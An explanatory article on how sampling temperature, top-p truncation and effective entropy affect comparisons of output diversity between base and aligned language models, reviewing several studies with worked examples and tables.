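# Why equal sampling temperature is not an equal footing for base and aligned models

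## Temperature, nucleus sampling and effective entropy

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model uses to make its next prediction. Because the draw is random, the same prompt usually leads to different texts on different runs. How much they differ depends partly on what the model learned in training and partly on the sampler's settings, the best known of which is temperature.

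Developers usually train a chat assistant in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions and answers the way its developers want. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic post-training sequence. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. They then train a separate reward model to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version. Newer recipes often replace the reward model with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and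 worse answers, and add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Researchers have repeatedly found that an aligned model's answers to a prompt resemble one another more than the base model's do. They usually test this with an equal-temperature comparison, in which they sample both models with identical settings and measure how much the outputs vary. Whether identical settings make the comparison fair depends on what temperature does to a probability distribution.

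### From scores to probabilities

For each token i in the vocabulary the model computes a score zᵢ, also called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and temperature T enters as a divisor:

p_T(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. At T = 1 the formula returns the probabilities the model learned, written p(i) from here on. As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token (if there is only one). As T grows without limit, every token's probability approaches the same value. Changing the temperature does not change how the tokens rank by probability.

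The formula can also be written using only the probabilities. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) raise each learned probability to the power 1/T and divide by the sum of the results, so that p_T(i) is proportional to p(i)^(1/T). In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the two forms are always equivalent. The second form makes it easier to see how temperature changes the odds between tokens. If one token is 16 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 4 times as likely at T = 2 and 256 times as likely at T = 0.5.

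The same thing happens with a real prompt. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) gives next-token probabilities for a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, odds of about 76 to one. At T = 3, they have 34.4% and 8.1%, and the odds fall to the cube root of 76, a little over four to one. The other 57% or so goes to the rest of the vocabulary, most of which is nonsense in that position.

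### Cutting off the tail

That leakage is why samplers rarely use temperature alone. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, drifted into incoherence. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. Their remedy, nucleus sampling (or top-p), keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, where k is fixed. Min-p sampling, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

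At a fixed nucleus threshold, the number of tokens kept varies with context. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the nucleus for the rainbow sentence contains only "light". In a second example from Nguyen and colleagues, a line of fantasy fiction that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", it takes four tokens ("was", "lasted", "between" and "left") to reach 90%. Holtzman and colleagues report that the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens across contexts.

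The two settings also interact. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so if the sampler applies temperature first, the nucleus includes more tokens. In the rainbow sentence at T = 3, the six tokens that Nguyen and colleagues list have a combined probability of only 54%, so a nucleus of 0.9 must include many more.

### Entropy and the effective number of choices

Since neither setting measures how random the sampling is, something else has to. The standard measure is entropy:

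H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is the average of −log p(i), the surprise at each outcome, weighted by how often the outcome occurs. It is zero when one token is certain and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, but its exponential is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of choices. A fair six-sided die has an entropy of log 6, about 1.79 nats, and the exponential of that is 6. If the die is loaded so that one face comes up half the time and the other five a tenth of the time each, the entropy drops to 1.50 nats and its exponential to about 4.5. The loaded die is then about as unpredictable as a fair die with four and a half faces.

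Effective entropy is the entropy of the distribution a sampler actually draws from, after temperature and truncation. Because this is the entropy that matters for sampling, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compute entropy on the truncated distribution. They then average it over the tokens of a model's own output and take the exponential, which gives the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. They found it two to five times lower in aligned models than in base models. The name comes from picturing all possible outputs as a tree. With a branching factor of B, a text of N tokens effectively has B^N versions, so small differences per token compound. Over twenty tokens, a branching factor of 2 gives about a million effective versions, while a branching factor of 1.2 gives about 38.

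### How entropy responds to temperature

For a fixed context and no truncation, entropy rises with temperature, and the rate has an exact expression. Write Z for the sum in the denominator of the softmax, and E[z] and Var(z) for the mean and variance of the scores when tokens occur with probabilities p_T. Because log p_T(i) = zᵢ/T − log Z, averaging gives H = log Z − E[z]/T. Differentiating with respect to T produces two terms in E[z]/T², which cancel, and leaves −(1/T) times the rate at which the mean score changes. The mean score falls as temperature rises, since less likely tokens turn up more often, and it falls at the rate Var(z)/T². Hence

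dH/dT = Var(z)/T³

Mattei and Loureiro prove the same result in terms of the inverse temperature 1/T, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) states it in the form above for attention weights, which also come from a softmax. Because a variance cannot be negative, entropy never falls as T rises, and it stays constant only if all the scores are equal. With top-p sampling, entropy also jumps up whenever another token enters the nucleus.

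The formula contains the variance of the scores, which differs between distributions. The table shows how much this matters in contexts with only two possible words, giving the effective number of choices at three temperatures.

| Probabilities at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

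Temperature has no effect on the even split. At T = 1, entropy rises by 0.43 nats per unit of temperature in the 90–10 context but by only 0.21 in the 99–1 context, even though the two scores are further apart in the 99–1 case. This is because the variance weights each score by its token's probability, so a token with a probability of 1% gets little weight.

The amount of randomness a given temperature produces depends on the distribution it is applied to. Mattei and Loureiro consider the distribution that has a chosen entropy and departs as little as possible from the model's own, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a single token is the most likely and none has probability zero, this is always the model's distribution at some temperature, but the temperature required depends on the original distribution. In their illustration, the target entropy is 0.9 nats, equivalent to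 about two and a half equally likely choices. A distribution of 90%, 9% and 1% reaches that target at T ≈ 2.7, whereas one of 40%, 35% and 25% reaches it at T ≈ 0.25.

All of this holds for one context at a time. Over a whole text, total entropy can fall as temperature rises, because the temperature at one step changes which contexts the later steps face. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which this happens. At T = 1, the first token is 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second token is nearly a coin toss after a 1 and 99% certain after a 0. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the probability that the first token is 0 from 40% to 48%, so the second token is nearly certain more often. Total entropy, as defined above, falls from about 1.08 to 1.05 nats. The effect is tiny and the model contrived, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real language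 models. It is still a reason to measure the entropy of generated text directly, since raising the temperature does not guarantee that total entropy rises.

### How researchers score diversity

Entropy describes the choice of each token, but readers care about whole outputs. A model may spread its probability over a dozen synonyms at every step and still give the same answer each time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) treats the diversity of token-level predictions and the diversity of generated outputs as separate quantities, and finds that the stages of post-training affect them differently.

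To score outputs, researchers sample several answers to each prompt and compare them. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at T = 1. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, also drew 16 per prompt, at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, from the open Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training. Both teams used three scores:

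- Wording: the number of distinct words and short word sequences in the set, with a correction for length.
- Meaning: a second neural network turns each output into a vector, and the score is the average distance between pairs of vectors.
- Logic: a classifier judges whether the statements in one output follow from those in another or contradict them.

Karouzos and colleagues added the Vendi score, which applies the idea of an effective number of choices to whole outputs. It runs from 1, when all 16 outputs mean the same thing, to 16, when they have nothing in common. Kirk and colleagues also took one output from each of the 500 prompts and scored the variety across them. This can reveal when a model writes in much the same way whatever the prompt.

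Whether alignment appears to reduce diversity can depend on the score, so a claim either way means little unless the reader knows which score was used. When Karouzos and colleagues had the models write stories, the score for diversity of wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the version of Olmo 3 trained to reason before answering, while the score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

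A high diversity score may also reflect errors, since sixteen wrong answers can easily differ more than sixteen right ones. A model that stops making mistakes will therefore lose diversity on every measure above. To separate this effect from a loss of diversity among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues took tasks with checkable answers and computed the meaning score twice, once on all outputs and once on the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of instructions about format, 83% of the drop in diversity remained among correct outputs. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% did, so most of the apparent loss there came from having fewer faulty programs.

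In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measure diversity by log loss, which requires no sampled outputs. Log loss is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to text written by people. A model that assigns very low probability to things people do write has a high log loss, however varied its own output looks.

### Four questions a comparison may ask

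Studies that compare base and aligned models are often after different things, and a protocol that suits one purpose may mislead for another. At least four questions are in play:

1. How did training change the learned distribution? This concerns the model itself, before any sampler setting reshapes its probabilities.
2. What does a user see at given settings? Here the sampler is part of the object of study, and the relevant temperature is the one in actual use.
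3. Is anything lost beyond sharpening? If post-training only concentrated the base model's probabilities, as a lower temperature would, then a higher temperature could undo it. If post-training also moved probability between tokens, or out of reach, no temperature could bring it back.
4. Is anything lost at equal quality? Raising the temperature of the aligned model buys variety at some cost in errors, and the base model's variety already includes errors of its own, so the comparison has to hold quality fixed.

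## How much sharper aligned models are

At T = 1, a sampler leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, apart from any truncation. If an aligned model's output then has lower entropy than its base model's, most of the difference must come from post-training. Yang, Li and Holtzman designed the branching factor to measure this difference, and their corrected estimate is a two- to fivefold reduction. *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025), the first version of the study, put the reduction at nearly tenfold.

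### Estimating the branching factor

Yang and Holtzman calculate entropy directly from its definition for short outputs, but there are too many possible long outputs to sum over. For these, they sample 50 outputs per prompt and divide each output's negative log-probability by its number of tokens. The average of these 50 values estimates the entropy per token, and the exponential of that average is the branching factor. For example, a 100-token output with a log-probability of −69 contributes 0.69 nats per token, which corresponds to a branching factor of 2.

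The shortcut works because the surprise at a randomly drawn token equals, on average, the entropy at that step. Individual draws deviate from that average, but over a long text the deviations largely cancel. In a check on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread between outputs shrank quickly over the first 50 tokens. The study's revised proof shows that each output's average surprise converges on the average entropy of the steps along that output. This is weaker than the claim in the first version, that all long outputs to a prompt would converge on the same average. Two outputs can still give different values if one passes through more predictable contexts than the other, which is a good reason to average over many outputs.

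The main experiments use base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. The models answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, wrote text that had to avoid certain words, and continued news articles, short stories and strings of random characters. The paper's first version gave average branching factors of about 12 for Llama-3-70B and 1.2 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The revised version reports the tenfold difference only for the first positions of the output, although one of its appendices still has the old averages. An overall two- to fivefold reduction in branching factor means that alignment removes 0.7 to 1.6 nats of entropy per token. Branching factors usually fall as a text goes on in both kinds of model, and the base model starts from a higher value.

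Yang and Holtzman changed one factor at a time and compared the average effects on the branching factor. Alignment had a larger effect than the model's size, its generation (Llama 2 or Llama 3) or the amount of information in the prompt. The size of alignment's effect still depends on the training recipe. Alignment also lowered the branching factor in OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the open models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, but by less than in Llama.

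A choice among synonyms can raise the branching factor without making outputs differ, and a low branching factor does not guarantee that outputs are similar. The revised version gives the example of a model whose branching factor is close to 1 because it picks one word 99% of the time, but whose rare alternative leads to a completely different text. In real models, the correlation between branching factor and variety of wording was strongly positive for some combinations of model and task and strongly negative for others.

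### The gap at a lower temperature

Yang and Holtzman also measured branching factors at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9, which they describe as standard benchmark settings. The models answered 200 questions from MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, after reasoning step by step. In this test, the gap between base and aligned models almost disappears. The last column gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, when only one sampled answer counts.

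| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.5 |

Temperature cannot be assumed to explain the whole change from a severalfold gap to almost none, because the earlier averages cover other kinds of text. Reasoning about an exam question may leave any model fewer choices than writing a story. A like-for-like comparison would need the MMLU values at T = 1, which Yang and Holtzman plot but do not print as numbers. They warn that the lower temperature reduces branching factors and makes direct comparison harder.

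These settings could hide a real difference between the models. Suppose that in some context the base model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the aligned model gives them 95% and 5%. At T = 1 and top-p 0.9, the base model keeps both words and has 1.65 effective choices, while the aligned model keeps only the more likely word and has exactly one. At T = 0.6 and the same top-p, the base model's probability for the more likely word rises to 91%, so it keeps only that word too. Both models now have exactly one choice, even though their learned distributions differ as much as before.

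This small gap compounds with each token. After 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.31 allows about ten times as many effective versions of an answer as one of 1.28. At these settings, the 70B base model's accuracy also varies much more from draw to draw than the 70B aligned model's. However, the branching factor is a poor guide to such variation across model sizes. The 70B base model and the 8B aligned model both have a branching factor of 1.31, but the 8B model's accuracy varies more.

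### Accuracy under different settings

The sampler's settings affect the quality of a base model's answers more than an aligned model's. Yang and Holtzman tested five models on MMLU-STEM at two temperatures, with and without truncation. The models were the two Llama pairs and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

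| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.6, no truncation | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation | Relative drop, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% |

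At T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9, the two 70B models are almost equally accurate. At T = 1 without truncation, the base model gets 36% of the questions wrong and the aligned model gets 24% wrong, a gap of more than 12 points. In an equal-temperature comparison at the second setting, some of the base model's extra variety would therefore probably consist of different wrong answers.

Yang and Holtzman's explanation is that a sharp distribution leaves the sampler little to change. If a model has only 1.2 effective choices per token, truncation has few plausible alternatives to remove. This fits the comparison within each pair, but model size also matters. The 8B aligned model loses slightly more of its accuracy than the 70B base model, so alignment alone does not make a model insensitive to sampling settings.

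### A few words from an aligned model

The branching factor is averaged over each model's own text, so the two models are measured in different contexts. An aligned model may score lower because it is more certain than the base model in the same context, or because its opening words lead into text that is predictable for both models. The prompts also differ, since Yang and Holtzman put them into the official chat format for the aligned models.

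One experiment tested the role of opening words with a technique called nudging. The base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word, and the base model continued from there. On Just-Eval-Instruct, a collection of instructions for testing assistants, most of these substitutions came early in the answer. The branching factor then fell faster than it did when the base model continued its own text. On MMLU it fell more slowly, but still considerably.

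Yang and Holtzman take this as evidence that the base model already contained the low-entropy continuations, and that alignment mainly steers a model towards them with stock phrases such as "Sure". The experiment supports that reading but does not settle it, because nudging intervenes where the base model is least certain. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the base model no longer making its most uncertain choices. If steering explains much of the gap, the base model would be nearly as predictable as the aligned model when continuing the aligned model's text. The averages would then exaggerate how much post-training sharpens the next-token distribution in any given context.

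### Reading the probabilities directly

When a question has few possible answers, one can compute the whole distribution without sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number between 1 and some limit N and calculated the probability of every number at T = 1 with no truncation. A model that follows the instruction should give every number the same probability, which gives a standard to compare against.

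Ansari calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens in the number and the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the result for 1 would include cases where the model goes on to write 17. Ansari also adds the probability of the same number with a space before it, because many models treat that as a different token. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, at T = 0.7. The most common number made up 58.7% of the valid answers, close to the calculated 57.9%.

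Fifteen pairs of base and aligned models gave usable answers. They come from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families and have at most 8 billion parameters. The base models received two example questions with answers and then the real question. The aligned models received the question in their chat format, with a reply that already began "Answer:", so that both kinds of model had to give the number next. Ansari measured each model's entropy deficit, which is the entropy of an even distribution minus the entropy of the model's answers. With 30 numbers to choose from, the deficit ranges from 0 nats for a perfectly even distribution to 3.40 for a model that always gives the same answer. Multiplying 30 by the exponential of minus the deficit gives the effective number of choices.

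| Pair | Deficit, base | Deficit, aligned | Effective choices, base | Effective choices, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.051 | 3.398 | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.669 | 3.187 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.038 | 1.929 | 28.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.040 | 1.532 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.029 | 0.806 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.059 | 0.208 | 28.3 | 24.4 |

The deficit was larger in the aligned model in all 15 pairs. The median was 0.14 nats for base models and 1.55 for aligned models, equivalent to a drop from about 26 effective choices to about 6. The size of the change varied widely between pairs. Post-training left Gemma-3-4B with a single answer, while SmolLM2-1.7B kept most of its original variety, so no fixed temperature correction could put all these pairs on an equal footing.

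To check whether truncation could account for the concentration, Ansari also measured total variation distance from an even distribution, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. Post-training increased this distance by 0.12 to 0.83. Applying top-p 0.95 at T = 1 added a median of only 0.035 and at most 0.082, so the learned probabilities account for nearly all of the concentration at that temperature. Truncation can have a larger effect at lower temperatures. In Qwen3-0.6B at T = 0.7, it raised the probability of the favourite number from 58% to 80% and left only five of the 30 numbers. The same model and settings left eleven on a second machine with a different number format, because tiny rounding differences changed which numbers were in the nucleus.

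The study gives an early sign that post-training can do more than sharpen the base model's distribution. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gives 17 most often, with a probability of 18%. The aligned version gives 15 with a probability of 99.3% and almost never gives 17. Lowering the base model's temperature would make 17 even more likely relative to 15, because temperature does not change the order of the tokens. The different prompt formats may account for some of the switch from 17 to 15.

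Calculating the probabilities removes sampling error, which matters most for unlikely answers. A number with a probability of 1% will be missing from more than a third of samples of 100 answers. Small samples also tend to make entropy look too low, because they leave out rare outputs. When Yang and Holtzman estimated the entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers by sampling, the estimate kept rising as they went from 4 samples to 64. The calculation also separates the model's own probabilities from the effect of the sampler, which a count of sampled answers mixes together.

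The method needs a short list of possible answers, which longer texts do not have. A distribution over single numbers also cannot show how an early choice affects later ones, or whether two differently worded essays make the same point. An even distribution is the right target for a random number, but few writing tasks have such a target. Ansari mainly used one English prompt and considered only replies that consisted of a valid number, which were a small minority for some models. The results are strong evidence that post-training sharpens a simple choice, but they do not measure the effect in ordinary prose.

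### Overconfidence and temperature

Researchers had encountered the same sharpening earlier as a calibration problem. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so answers it gives an 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. At Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by comparing the probabilities that models gave to lettered multiple-choice options with how often those options were correct. Their largest pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated in this format. Versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests.

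A temperature of 2.5 is a large correction. With two options, it lowers a probability of 99% to about 86%. If post-training had only applied a temperature of 0.4 to a well-calibrated model, T = 2.5 would reverse it exactly. The success of a single temperature therefore suggests that much of the change in those early models resembled uniform sharpening, at least for the choice between a few letters. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might produce changes that temperature could not fix. Good calibration also doesn't show that the temperature restored the base model's probabilities. It only requires the probabilities to match the rate of correct answers on average, and two quite different distributions can both do that.

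Later work found that one temperature for every token was too crude. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that reinforcement learning from human feedback disturbs calibration by different amounts in different places. They train a small addition to the model that predicts a temperature for each token from the model's internal features. This improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. If the best temperature varies from token to token, a single setting will overcorrect in some places and undercorrect in others.

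Raising the temperature also does little to reduce a model's preference for confident language. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt at the highest available temperatures. A reward model trained on human preferences showed a similar bias, giving confident phrases an average score of 0.8 and doubtful ones −1.9.

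## What a comparison at equal settings shows

Most comparisons of base and aligned models sample both at the same temperature. This is simple to do and report, and researchers don't have to justify separate settings. But they still have to choose the shared temperature, and that choice can affect the size of the diversity gap and, in some cases, its direction.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a question has 33 possible answers, three good and thirty poor, and each model picks a whole answer in one step. The base model gives the good answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 and each poor answer 0.01, so at T = 1 it answers poorly 30% of the time. The aligned model gives each good answer a probability of one third, so it never answers poorly.

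At T = 1, the good answers contribute 0.367, 0.322 and 0.230 nats to the base model's entropy, and the thirty poor ones together contribute 1.382. The total is 2.300 nats, or exp(2.300) = 10.0 effective choices. The poor answers have 30% of the probability but contribute 60% of the entropy, because each is rare and therefore has high surprisal.

Sampling at T = 0.5 first raises each probability to the power 1/0.5, which is 2. The good answers become 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, and each poor answer becomes 0.0001. Dividing all 33 results by their total, 0.213, gives the good answers 75.1%, 18.8% and 4.7%, and leaves 1.4% for all the poor ones together. The entropy is now 0.78 nats, or 2.2 effective choices.

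The aligned model has 3.0 effective choices at every temperature, because its three equal probabilities stay equal when raised to any positive power and its zero probabilities stay zero.

| Shared temperature | Effective choices, base | Effective choices, aligned | Poor answers from base | Effective choices among good answers, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 56% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 30% | 2.6 |
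| 0.61 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 2.0 |

Comparing the same two models with the same measure of diversity gives different results at different temperatures. A researcher who sampled both models at T = 1.5 would report that alignment had removed 86% of the effective choices. At T = 1 the loss would be 70%, and at T ≈ 0.61 there would be no loss. At T = 0.5 the aligned model would have 37% more effective choices than the base model.

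The last column leaves out the poor answers and rescales the probabilities of the other three to sum to one. The aligned model then has 3.0 effective choices in every row, while the base model has at most 2.8. In this example, the aligned model's apparent loss of effective choices at the higher temperatures comes entirely from poor answers it no longer gives.

The nucleus threshold (top-p) can change the result in the same way. With T = 1 and top-p at 0.9, the base model's three good answers add up to 0.70, so the sampler needs twenty of the thirty equally likely poor ones to reach the threshold. After rescaling, the base model has about 7.0 effective choices, and 22% of its answers are poor. With top-p at 0.7, the sampler keeps only the three good answers, and the base model has 2.6 effective choices. The aligned model has 3.0 at both thresholds, because any two of its answers add up to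 only 67%. At the same temperature, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore turns a large apparent loss of effective choices into a small apparent gain.

Using both settings together gives a similar result. At T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9, the base model in the example has 2.2 effective choices and gives no poor answers. Real base and aligned models had nearly equal branching factors at this combination.

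### What the example simplifies

Real models choose one token at a time and rarely face a clean division between good and poor answers. But the most consequential simplification is that the aligned model's distribution is perfectly even across the good answers. Few real aligned models are like that. Several of the aligned models that Ansari asked for a random number put most of their probability on one answer.

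Suppose post-training had only sharpened the base model, squaring each probability and rescaling. The aligned model at any temperature would then match the base model at half that temperature.

| Shared temperature | Effective choices, base | Effective choices, sharpened base |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The gap still shrinks as the temperature falls, from 16 effective choices to less than one, but it never changes sign, because the sharpened model always has the lower effective temperature and lowering a single distribution's temperature never raises its entropy. So if an aligned model has higher entropy than its base model in the same context at the same temperature, without truncation, post-training must have done something other than sharpen every probability by the same power. This inference is weaker over whole texts, since temperature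 also changes which contexts a model reaches.

### When equal settings are the right choice

Equal settings are still appropriate for studying how training changed the learned distribution. The setting to use is T = 1 without truncation, because it leaves the learned probabilities unaltered. Truncation distorts the comparison and affects the two models unequally. In the worked example, top-p 0.9 removed three of the base model's ten effective choices and none of the aligned model's.

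In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had the base version of Llama 3.1 and four aligned versions play rock, paper, scissors against a program that could read their unaltered next-token probabilities. The program added up the probability of each move and played whatever would beat the most likely one. In the long run, a player that chooses evenly at random breaks even against this program, and any preference makes it lose points.

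West and Potts sampled at T = 1, with top-k and top-p set to keep the full distribution. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. The scores below are wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds. The table also gives scores for hide-and-seek, in which the model picks a hiding place and the program searches the one it rates most likely. A player choosing uniformly at random would score 71.4 in that game. Tulu is a family of open training recipes, here applied to Llama, and "SFT" marks the version that received only supervised fine-tuning.

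| Model | Rock, paper, scissors, 8B | Rock, paper, scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four columns, though it was still some way from playing evenly. Its most likely move in rock, paper, scissors tended to have a probability near one half, while the 70B version of Llama-Instruct put almost all its probability on one move in some rounds. The aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

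These scores are good evidence about the learned probabilities, but they don't establish how well an aligned model could play. The published games all use T = 1, and a higher temperature could make the model's moves less predictable. West and Potts tried higher temperatures on a different task, picking a random number, and the aligned models' answers were still less evenly spread than the base model's.

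Equal settings are also useful for studying what users see. If a service runs two models at the same default settings and its users never change them, sampling both models at those settings shows what those users will get. This applies only if people actually use both models at those settings. People who work with base models often lower the temperature to keep the text coherent, so a comparison at T = 1 doesn't show the base model output they would see.

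Even at T = 1, whether an aligned model looks more random than its base model can depend on what the researcher counts. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers between 0 and 10 in a single reply, three of the four aligned 70B models used the eleven numbers more evenly overall than the base model did. They did so by avoiding repeats, which made their sequences look less random in another respect. The aligned models most often produced no repeats, while the base model most often produced three, the most likely number in a truly random sequence of that length.

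### Settings in published comparisons

Much of the literature on lost diversity relies on comparisons at equal settings. Kirk and colleagues, for example, sampled at T = 1 throughout when they compared supervised fine-tuning with the full training sequence ending in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In slides on that work, Kirk and Mediratta describe a trade-off in which diversity is higher after supervised fine-tuning and performance on unfamiliar inputs is better after RLHF.

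Three other studies cover more settings and models. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B at T = 1. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used each model family's default temperature and then two higher ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with four kinds of preference training at T = 0.1 and T = 1.

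The table lists what each study compared and whether the gap it found between base and aligned models could depend on the sampling setting. It marks studies from before 2025 as history because they tested models several generations old.

| Study | Models compared | Sampling | Finding | Could the gap depend on the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | T = 1 | Less variety after RLHF | Yes. They used only one temperature. |
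| Mohammadi, 2024 (history) | Llama-2-7B, base and chat | T = 1 | Lower token entropy and more similar texts from the chat model | Yes, in size at least. The entropy gap at T = 1 does describe the models themselves. |
| Murthy and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Mostly instruction-tuned models and preference-trained ones | T = 0.7, 0.9 or 1 by family, then 1.5 and 2 | Usually similar or less variety after preference training | Yes. In a task about colours, the Gemma models were an exception when the temperature varied. |
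| West and Potts, 2025 | Llama 3.1, base and four aligned versions | T = 1, no truncation in the rock, paper, scissors set-up | Aligned models more predictable in numbers and games | In size, yes. For single random numbers the direction held at higher temperatures. |
| Janiak and colleagues, 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning and four kinds of preference training | T = 0.1 and T = 1 | Small differences in overall diversity | Yes. One method changes from more to less diverse than the baseline. |

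Only two of the five studies report results for a base model. Kirk and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues start from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the gaps they measure leave out any diversity that stage removed. Murthy and colleagues included one true base model, Llama 2, but dropped its results from both tasks because too many of its replies were invalid. Most of the comparisons are between an earlier and a later stage of post-training, although all five studies are often cited for the claim that alignment reduces diversity.

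Mohammadi's experiments give the most concrete picture of a gap at T = 1. In one, each model invented 100 customers, one at a time, who then reviewed a coffee machine. The base model's customers had a wide range of nationalities, all sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, and ages from under ten to nearly seventy. The chat model's customers were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, had only six personality types, and were all 28 to 35 years old. Nearly all were women, and their reviews were almost uniformly enthusiastic.

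In a second experiment, both models continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. On a scale where 1 means identical use of words, the average similarity between two continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. The chat model's texts fell into four distinct groups.

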